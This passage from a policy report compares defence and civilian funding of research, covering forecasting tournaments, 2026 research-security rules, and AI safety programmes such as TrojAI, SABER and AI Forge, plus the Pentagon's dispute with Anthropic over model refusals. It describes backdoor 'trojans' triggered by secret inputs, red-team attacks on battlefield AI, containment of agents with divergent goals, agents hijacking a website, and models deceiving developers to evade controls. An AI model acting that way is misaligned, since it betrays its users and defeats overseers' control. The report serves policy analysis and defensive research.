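Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last. The project's best statistical method also improved accuracy by giving more weight to people with good records and pushing the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Its forecasts were 60 per cent more accurate than the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone, and 40 per cent more accurate than those of the other teams.

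The researchers published these results in psychology journals and named IARPA as their funder. IARPA (2017) announced the release of millions of individual forecasts from the four years of the competition. By all four measures, this work was more open than much civilian research, which is often published without its data.

IARPA could be open because it wanted a better method of forecasting, and because the answers to its questions would appear in the news. It also did not need the trust of people in dangerous places, since its volunteers made forecasts on a website and three-quarters of them were American citizens. An interviewer who asked villagers about a local insurgency on behalf of IARPA would probably have found it much harder to gain their trust, however openly the agency disclosed its role.

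One part of the work did stay mostly secret, a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran for their own staff, who could use classified information. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, report that the project's forecasts were 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market's on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. They concede that the two groups used different systems, and that they don't know which 139 of the year's 161 questions were compared. The well-known claim that superforecasters did 30 per cent better than analysts with access to secret intercepts comes from a newspaper column, and nobody outside the government can check it. Even the market's advantage over ordinary intelligence reports remains in dispute, as Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*.

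### What researchers lose by leaving

NSF could have paid for most of the tournament, but it could not have run the comparison with the secret market, because only a sponsor inside the intelligence agencies could persuade analysts to forecast the same questions and then release the results.

A researcher who leaves a defence or intelligence sponsor may lose access to classified data. Most university researchers lose little this way, because they have no clearance and never saw such data. Their greater loss is a programme manager who knows which records exist, such as the captured Iraqi archives, and can ask for their release.

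Users with security clearances matter because they can check a model against facts they cannot share. Suppose the political scientist with the Navy grant forecasts fighting in a district, and none follows. In public data this looks like a false alarm. A naval officer may know that the local army moved in troops because of a warning, and can tell her not to change the model, perhaps without explaining why. Without that feedback, she might change it and make the forecasts worse.

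Insiders are not always eager to help. The government's case study of the tournament reports that intelligence analysts were reluctant to give numerical forecasts that others could score, and that anonymity made it easier for them to do so. An outside funder would find it difficult to arrange even anonymous forecasting. Still, some Minerva researchers had gained no contact with the armed services, so they would not have lost any feedback by leaving a defence body.

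### Does open publication help adversaries?

Some dual-use findings could help people do harm. Extremist recruiters could use a study of which approaches work best on teenagers. An enemy who can feed false signals to radar software could use an experiment showing that tired officers accept almost any advice from that software.

The danger of publishing this research depends mainly on how detailed it is. The general finding that tired people trust machines too much is useful to hospitals and airlines, and an enemy would learn little from it beyond common sense. But a government has good reason to classify the failure rate of a particular radar system in current service. Openness also helps defence, since outside scholars can find mistakes in a forecast before a commander relies on it.

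Corson's reassuring finding concerned the Soviet Union and technology, so it may not hold for social science or for China. Either way, moving the research to a civilian agency would not reduce the risk, because foreign officers can read an article about radar operators just as easily if NSF paid for it.

In recent years American officials have paid more attention to the people researchers work with. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* traces this to a memorandum President Trump issued in the last week of his first term. It called for tighter protection of research, and the Biden administration carried it forward. Since then, the idea behind NSDD-189, that open universities make the country stronger, has been losing influence.

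### The security checks of 2026

The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions it regards as security risks, known as the Section 1286 list after the law that required it. Most of the 130 entries are in China, and the rest are in Russia and Iran. In July 2026 the Pentagon added some prominent civilian universities. Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that American universities do with these institutions or their employees, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026).

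In August the Pentagon told 30 universities, including Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to audit their foreign collaborations within two weeks. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The results came in October, and *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026) reports more than 80 actions to end relationships, some with organisations that were not on the list. The Pentagon did not announce that any of the 30 would lose money, but it hinted at more audits.

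These audits covered all of a university's foreign ties, so a professor who moved her own grant to NSF would still have been covered if her university still wanted Pentagon money.

The Pentagon's routine checks had been understaffed before this. Its inspector general found that two people were overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards, and the department said it would use AI to screen researchers. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, adds that writing an article with a scientist in China was not enough by itself for an American researcher to lose a grant.

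NSF used to weigh the risks of each case. In July 2026 it announced a full ban instead (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The table compares this plan with the Pentagon's ban. The details of NSF's plan come from the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* (2026) and Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*.

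| | Pentagon | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | acts of Congress | NSF letter of 8 July 2026 |
| Foreign organisations covered | 130 institutions on one list | organisations on 12 government lists, including companies |
| Work with their employees | barred | barred |
| Researchers' outside posts and funding | must be disclosed, and may count against a proposal | no post at, or research money from, a listed organisation |
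| Exceptions | case-by-case waivers | none announced |
| Start | in force | planned for fiscal 2027 |

NSF told researchers that the change brought it into line with the Pentagon, but its plan is stricter in several ways. It covers more organisations and requires senior researchers to certify that they comply. A university that knowingly submits a false certificate could face penalties for defrauding the government. NSF has also not defined "collaboration", which Steptoe warns might include joint articles, visiting scholars and shared data. McKenzie reports that on 4 December research groups were still asking NSF to refine the restrictions.

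NSF's ban is also harder to reconcile with NSDD-189. The Pentagon's ban falls under the directive's exception for statutes because Congress wrote it into law, whereas NSF announced its ban in a letter. NSF could argue that it is only choosing what to fund, or find support in another statute, but a rule about whom scholars may work with restricts how they conduct research.

The remaining differences between agencies may not last. In May the White House budget office proposed rules for all federal grants. They would bar collaboration with whole "countries of concern", including China, according to *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites a report in Science. If the office adopts that ban, an American scholar who wants a Chinese co-author will face the same obstacle at every agency.

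For now, a scholar who moved from Pentagon to NSF funding would gain no freedom to work with Chinese universities and might lose some. The move would still help applied researchers whose Pentagon contracts require approval to publish. It would also help researchers who do interviews abroad, because they could truthfully say that a civilian agency was funding them.

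## Which AI safety research do defence bodies fund, and who else does?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, secure, understandable and responsive to human intentions, and includes testing them for dangerous abilities. Defence and intelligence agencies were funding parts of it years before ChatGPT appeared. They have mostly funded research on whether an enemy could fool or sabotage a system, and whether its test performance predicts how it will behave in use.

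### Deception and sabotage

Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image-recognition system mistake one object for another. DARPA's programme on this problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* describes attackers needing less and less knowledge of the systems they attacked. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) call the existing defences "brittle", because researchers had designed them against individual attacks and had weak methods for testing them.

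GARD therefore built shared tests as well as defences. DARPA released the programme's testbed, datasets and software to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). It planned to wind the programme down in fiscal 2024 and pass the tools to other parts of the Pentagon.

IARPA, which ran the forecasting tournament, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect sabotage in AI models. The programme looked for "trojans", which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model, for example by tampering with its training data. A model with a trojan works normally until it meets a particular trigger. A sabotaged network monitor, for instance, might catch every intruder except those whose traffic carries a secret mark. IARPA concentrated on models that had finished training, because many organisations buy or download models and never see the training data.

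Universities and companies wrote programs to detect trojans. Evaluators ran these programs on models the teams had not seen, and IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion works backwards to the input that sets off a trojan's hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

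The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain the model was clean. For large language models, Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search. Reese managed the programme and had reason to present it favourably, which makes these admissions more believable.

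TrojAI could start working on language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. Governments can fund outside research on AI, but companies largely decide which models have internals that outside researchers can examine.

### Guarantees and battlefield tests

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2018, looked for ways to keep checking, during operation, that vehicles and aircraft with learned components stay within safe limits. A later programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), seeks mathematical guarantees about generative AI. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, its manager, Shafto, says that researchers now judge models almost entirely by experiment and have essentially no way to predict how the models will perform in use.

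Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 93.6 to 96.4 per cent, but that range applies only to questions drawn at random from the same pool. If soldiers word their questions differently, the model may do much worse. DARPA makes the same criticism of giving AI systems quizzes designed for people. Its *AIQ* programme tests whether mathematics combined with better measurement can establish when an ability will appear, when it will not, and why. DARPA is working on it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department.

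DARPA's CLARA programme is also funding research that combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists medical decisions and supply chains as possible uses. Proposals were due in April 2026, and DARPA expected them to be unclassified.

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is much more military. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI under controlled conditions, but DARPA's *SABER* says that nobody has shown them working in operational settings. The agency wants to build a red team, a group of attackers, to test autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the Pentagon could deploy within one to three years. Each exercise lasts at least a week, and the attackers receive different amounts of information about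 their targets so that DARPA can measure how much inside knowledge helps them.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the programme's rules. SABER is a Secret programme, and anyone who attends the exercises needs a security clearance. Researchers can probably do much unclassified work between exercises, but even university subcontractors must get DARPA's approval before they publish. The programme covers ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones. It doesn't cover improving defences, although the attackers will tell the defending team what they find. SABER may therefore make American systems safer, but a civilian science agency would have trouble justifying funding for the work.

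DARPA's descriptions of AIQ and SABER give no budgets. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the company won a $3.7 million AIQ contract to lead testing and evaluation. The agency's budget documents don't help much. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* summarises a fiscal 2026 request of $360.5 million for a new DARPA basic research line that covers AI assurance alongside quantum technologies, new materials and field anaesthesia.

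### Social research on AI

The Pentagon also funded a little research on the social side of AI, and most or all of it ended in 2025. In 2023 Minerva chose six projects for DECUR, its partnership with military colleges. One, led by Scott Jarvis of the University of Utah and Gwyneth Sutherlin of the National Defense University, used cognitive linguistics to study how AI design differs between cultures and what that means for ethics. Social Science Space reported that the six projects would receive $2 million in total over three to four years, an average of about $333,000 each. A project on that schedule would have had at least several months left when the Pentagon cancelled its social science portfolio in March 2025.

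Evans's team also lost its Army study of AI policy in 2025. The researchers had wanted to ensure that agencies bought and used AI in ways that served wider national security goals. According to the cancellation notice, the project "no longer effectuates the program's goals or agency priorities". Evans found this odd because AI was supposed to be a top priority for the military. He does not say how much money the project lost.

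These financial losses were small, but the subject matters for safety. Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, told Riddle that nearly everything that can go wrong with AI happens where people and AI interact. He mentioned people growing attached to chatbots and the problem of knowing when to trust a system's output. The experiment described at the start, with officers and faulty radar software, is research of this kind. DARPA's programmes would help establish how often the software is wrong, but researchers would still need to test whether officers notice the errors.

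### Does the Pentagon supply 80 per cent of government AI money?

Evans writes that the Pentagon provides more than 80 per cent of government funding for AI, but gives no source. His figure is believable for contracts. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, examined federal AI contracts up to August 2023 and found that the Pentagon's could be worth about $4.3 billion of a possible $4.6 billion. But those sums are maximums that agencies may never spend, and the contracts cover products and services as well as research.

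The figure is harder to believe for research alone, because NSF and the National Institutes of Health both fund a good deal of AI research through grants, which a count of contracts leaves out. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists bodies as varied as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs' National AI Institute in its fiscal 2026 budget supplement. The list does not show what each body spends, so Evans's claim is unproven for research. The claim also cannot be applied to safety research, which is a small part of either total.

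### The civilian funders

The main civilian body for AI safety in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. CAISI tests companies' models, particularly for abilities that affect national security, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon. The companies take part voluntarily. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, slightly less than Minerva had received four years earlier.

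NSF has run at least one competition specifically for AI safety. In 2023 it started the $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with two linked philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The arrangement resembled the joint competition of 2008, except that NSF's partners were private donors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI was in 2024. It belongs to the science ministry, and in 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests advanced models and gives grants, including through the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund launched in 2025 with money or computing from companies, charities and other public bodies. The institute is civilian, but when the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute that year, ministers said it would work with the defence ministry's laboratory.

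Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is modelled on DARPA but has no military mission. In 2024 it set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that sought mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. AIQ has a similar aim, which suggests that some of this research would look much the same under a civilian funder.

Philanthropies have long been important funders of AI safety research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. AI companies do a large share of the work and do not usually publish what they spend on it. They also control access to the most capable models, and government grants cannot substitute for that access.

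Defence and civilian work are less clearly separated here than they were for Minerva. NIST hosted TrojAI's public leaderboard and supplied many of its evaluators, and it is DARPA's partner on AIQ. It also takes part in the Pentagon's newest programme, AI Forge, through CAISI.

### What AI Forge will study

AI Forge came from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told DARPA to lead a research programme with CAISI and NSF. On 1 June 2026, DARPA introduced a list of research problems and asked universities what they could contribute. Nearly 130 responded, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*.

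DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 problems, five each in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability means finding out why a model behaves as it does. Its problems include tracing which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and working out why a system failed after a long series of steps when nobody can see inside it. The AI control problems include designing models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help, and containers that hold an AI agent safely even if its goals differ from its operator's. The adversarial robustness problems continue the work of GARD and TrojAI, and extend it to groups of agents that must keep working after an enemy has taken over some of them.

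The problems came out of a workshop in January 2026, attended by eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. NSF and CAISI gave guidance on the list of problems. DARPA plans to revise it every six months, so the topics could change much faster than Minerva's did.

DARPA is only partly right to say that private industry has neglected these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, have published interpretability research for years, and every company that sells AI agents wants to keep them under control. DARPA's claim is stronger for the narrower military needs on the list, such as stopping an agent from carrying secrets between networks with different levels of classification.

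The list also includes some military judgements. One listed problem is that systems that keep learning after deployment give an enemy a continuing chance to corrupt them. DARPA judges that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A civilian panel might first have asked whether a weapon should learn in the field at all. The list has little on the social questions that the Pentagon stopped funding in 2025. It includes the risk that fluent but false explanations could lead people to trust a system too much, but the proposed remedy is technical.

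### Who chooses the projects

NSF helped to develop AI Forge but does not run an ordinary NSF competition for it. GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page proposal. Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, collects the proposals and passes them to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. The winners sign subcontracts with Riverside Research, so they do not become NSF grantees.

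GovSignals does not name the council's members, but it lists 13 government sponsors, of which only NSF and CAISI are civilian. If the council had the same mix, defence and intelligence officials would have a large majority, but the sponsors may not have equal seats or votes. The companies that helped set the topics may also have a say, since NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum of industry, university and government participants that will "identify, fund and manage" the research. GovSignals mentions a technical review but not who carries it out, whereas applicants in 2008 knew that an NSF programme officer would choose outside reviewers.

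Projects last a year. In a letter reprinted in Marge's *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's programme manager suggested awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round had a limit of $1.5 million. Teams also get cloud access to advanced models and computing. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part in the pitch.

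The publication terms are much freer than SABER's. The work must qualify as fundamental research, and DARPA wants teams to release what they produce under open-source licences. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reports that the first round has closed, and the company's other page shows no active projects or published results.

### The agreement of October 2026

In October 2026 the Pentagon and NSF signed a broad memorandum of understanding on science and technology. In its announcement, reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the Pentagon lists AI Forge as one of three initial areas of joint interest, with "$40 million" in brackets after it. The Pentagon does not say there who will pay the money or over how many years.

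The $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects at $1.5 million each, and fewer if it also has to cover computing and Riverside Research's costs. That sum is more than the $30 million the Pentagon said it saved by ending its social science research, though the announcement does not connect the two.

The memorandum commits the agencies to less than the 2008 one did. Under it, they "may identify opportunities" for joint work, depending on their priorities and available resources. The other two initial areas are X-Labs and a network of programmable laboratories, for which the Pentagon has promised $200 million starting in fiscal 2028. Social science is not among the three. AI Forge was well under way before October, so the memorandum formalised its place in the agencies' relationship but did not create it.

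The table lists the main funders. The British, CAISI and NSF figures are from the years shown and may have changed.

| Funder and programme | Research | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA: GARD (due to end in fiscal 2024) | defending models against deception | unknown | tools and datasets released |
| IARPA: TrojAI (ended) | hidden triggers in models | unknown | public datasets, scores and final report |
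| DARPA: Assured Autonomy | safety checks on learning machines in operation | unknown | unknown |
| DARPA: AIQ | mathematical guarantees for generative AI | total unknown; one contract of $3.7 million | unknown |
| DARPA: CLARA | machine learning combined with rules | unknown | unclassified proposals; other rules unknown |
| DARPA: SABER | attacks on battlefield AI | unknown | DARPA must approve; some work is secret |
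| DARPA, NSF and CAISI: AI Forge | interpretability, control and robustness | $40 million; payer and period unknown | fundamental research, open-source licences |
| Pentagon: Minerva project on AI (portfolio cancelled 2025) | AI design across cultures | a share of $2 million | unclassified |
| Army: AI policy project (cancelled 2025) | effect of predictions on defence policy | unknown | unknown |
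| NSF and philanthropies: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | safety of learning systems | $20 million (2023) | normal NSF rules |
| CAISI | tests of advanced models | up to $10 million (fiscal 2024); current budget and staff unknown | some evaluations published |
| UK AI Security Institute | tests of advanced models, and grants | £66 million a year (2025) | some results published |
| ARIA: Safeguarded AI | mathematical guarantees | £59 million (2024) | unknown |
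| Coefficient Giving | technical safety research | about $40 million in one call (2025) | unknown |
| AI companies | safety of their own models | unknown | each company decides |

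## Does the case for moving social science carry over to AI safety research?

Moving a DARPA programme on AI safety to NSF or CAISI would raise the same questions about money, topics and secrecy as moving Minerva did. But because the record is much shorter, much of the argument has to rest on inference. The best new evidence comes from the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic, although that dispute was about buying AI models, not research grants.

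### What a civilian sponsor could offer

Soldiers, doctors and office workers increasingly use the same AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply the government version of Claude to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A finding about why such a model deceives its users would matter far outside the military, and an agency that serves the whole country has more reason to publish it than a defence agency does.

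Outside experts also need to be able to check the work, because nobody can tell what a model will do just by inspecting it. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, said in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it was getting harder to understand why models act as they do. People therefore have to rely on tests, and one team's tests can miss a fault that another team's would catch.

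A military buyer may also want fewer limits on its systems than the public would. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Researchers paid by the same department might avoid asking whether some lawful uses are unsafe, and its officials might not fund anyone who did. This is an inference, since the order covered contracts for services, not research.

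Defence bodies still have reason to care about safety, because software that mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one can kill the army's own soldiers. The military's interests conflict with the public's when limiting a system would protect other people but make it less useful in war.

### What defence bodies can do that NSF cannot

Defence bodies run the systems that most need testing, and outsiders often cannot see how they behave. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see those scores and has no direct view of how the military uses the model. A professor funded by a civilian agency such as the NSF would have even less access.

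Defence bodies also have classified test data, and they can act on a result. The Pentagon can ground a faulty drone, retrain its crew or refuse to pay the supplier, while NSF can only publish the finding. Minerva is a reason for caution, because the Pentagon funded that research for 17 years and many Pentagon staff never learned what the programme did. The argument is stronger for a programme such as SABER, because it tests vehicles and drones that the Pentagon could deploy within three years, and staff there presumably want to know whether they work.

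### The money would be no easier to move

Congress funds both NSF and CAISI through the commerce, justice and science bill, so a DARPA programme moved to either agency would face the same ceiling as Minerva.

The $40 million that the Pentagon has linked to AI Forge is four times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in fiscal 2024. An agency of that size could not absorb the programme without new money. NSF could, since $40 million is less than 0.5 per cent of its budget, but the projects would probably shrink. In an ordinary NSF competition, a typical team would get between an eighth and a quarter of what AI Forge offers for a year, which might be too little for research that needs a lot of computing power.

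In other respects, AI safety is better protected than social science. The White House has made AI a research priority, and philanthropies and companies pay for much of the field, so the loss of one government programme would not end it. But the loss of Evans's AI policy study suggests that technical work is better protected than social research.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

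Anthropic's case was partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company objected on moral grounds too, saying that removing the limits would contradict the values it was founded on. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

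The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use its weapons within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that no company would hold a veto over his department. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, added that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. It is hard for a commander to plan around software that may refuse a task halfway through.

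At the end of February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the law in question did not cover what Anthropic had done. She noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers that would have treated the company as essential to national security. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

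On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which is broader because it covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority applied this to training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He found no retaliation because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that any contractor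 might now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts also seem to disagree about what Anthropic could do to the military's software, mostly because they looked at different stages. Lin found that the company has no access to Claude once the government has installed it. The appeals judges worried about restrictions the company builds in during training, before delivery.

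On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

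### Who decides what counts as a failure?

The disagreement over refusals is the most useful part of this dispute for research policy. Anthropic regards some refusals as a safety feature, while the Pentagon regards them as a defect. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 military requests and it refuses 40 of them, 30 because it could not do the task reliably and 10 for no good reason. If the model handles all the others correctly, a tester who counts every refusal as a failure will report 96 per cent reliability. A tester who counts only the 10 unjustified refusals will report 99 per cent from the same data. The sponsor of the test may well influence which figure appears in the summary.

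The Pentagon's conflict of interest is fairly direct. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum justifying its exclusion, also oversees the department's research, including DARPA. After the September ruling he wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" the company's arguments. This conflict is a reason to want a second tester outside his control, though it is not evidence that he has interfered with any research.

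Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because it was judging its own product and had a reputation for caution to protect. Neither case depended on whether Claude could control a weapon reliably. An independent test would have been better evidence than either side's assurances.

The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from both OpenAI and Google employees and retired senior military officers. Some AI researchers may nevertheless refuse Pentagon grants after this dispute, as many anthropologists did. If they do, the Pentagon will hear less from the people most worried about military AI, which is the selection bias Gusterson predicted for Minerva.

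A civilian agency would not have been much safer from this dispute. President Trump's order covered every agency, so it required both CAISI and the Army to stop using Claude.

### How AI safety differs from social science

Much of the most important AI safety work takes place inside companies, and so does much of the secrecy. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. A legal duty to report the incident might have brought it to light sooner, but moving university grants from DARPA to NSF would not have.

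AI safety researchers also depend on companies for access to models. A social scientist can still study a civil war from public records even if the Navy takes back its patrol reports. A researcher tracing how a model reaches a decision needs enough computing power to run it many times, as well as its parameters, which companies rarely release for their best models. Access to unreleased models is even harder to get. If AI Forge moved to NSF, its researchers could lose their access to advanced models unless that access was renegotiated. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a partial remedy. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that her plan would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need to assess risks. Such a rule would help researchers regardless of who funded them, provided they counted as qualified testers.

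Technical AI research avoids the problem that ended Project Camelot, because a laboratory can measure how often a model fails without people abroad having to trust its sponsor. Civilian sponsorship therefore helps technical AI research much less than it helps researchers who do interviews.

Some test results are dangerous to publish. A team that checks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon will end up with a list of questions that worked. It can usually publish the overall score safely, but not the list. A civilian agency that took over such tests would therefore need secure storage and staff with clearances. Most interpretability research carries less risk, and the Pentagon already allows AI Forge teams to publish it.

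Speed also matters more in AI safety research. The joint competition of 2008 took 14 months. A theory of civil war will usually still be useful after a delay like that, but a test designed for one AI model may be out of date before the funding arrives.

### Three bills for a civilian tester

Three bills proposed in Congress would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Because the bills cover companies' models, they would add civilian testing alongside the Pentagon's research without moving any of that research. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

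| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | independent organisations | independent organisations | government staff inside the companies |
| Main rule | no binding federal safety standards | approval needed before release | government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release |

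Under the July version of FRONTIER, summarised in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the testing organisations and receive reports of serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Trahan revised the bill in November. In September, before his own bill, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

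The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest because it would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

Access to classified work matters most for defence research, and Hashim and colleagues do not mention it for any of the three bills. The nearest provision is in FRONTIER's forerunner, the Great American AI Act. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office says that companies could remove material from their published safety reports to protect national security. That provision affects what the public may read, but would not let Commerce staff test a model on a classified network.

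What follows is inferred from the bills' main features. Government staff inside a company under the SAFE AI Act might see a military version of a model before delivery. The private testers in FRONTIER and MONITOR would need security clearances to do the same, and the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its own clearances. Even then, they would be testing the model and not the finished weapon, which also depends on sensors, military data and other software. To cover defence systems, a bill would have to give named civilian staff clearances and the right to test those systems.

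Congress could also put the work in an agency that already handles secrets. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. That department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so it has secure computers and scientists with clearances. The weapons work would also make the programme less clearly civilian than one at Commerce.

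Whichever department gets the job will need funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for regulation, warns that a requirement for CAISI's approval would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". It adds that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five leading companies to cover. That favours the approach in the SAFE AI Act, as long as Congress pays for the staff.

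The change of majority in January improves the chances of a bill. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' powers. President Trump has also resisted anything that might slow the industry.

### Testing a targeting system

Where a particular project should go is a matter of judgement and depends mostly on what the researchers need. If a system picks out military vehicles in drone footage, for example, the army wants to know how often the system labels a civilian vehicle as a target.

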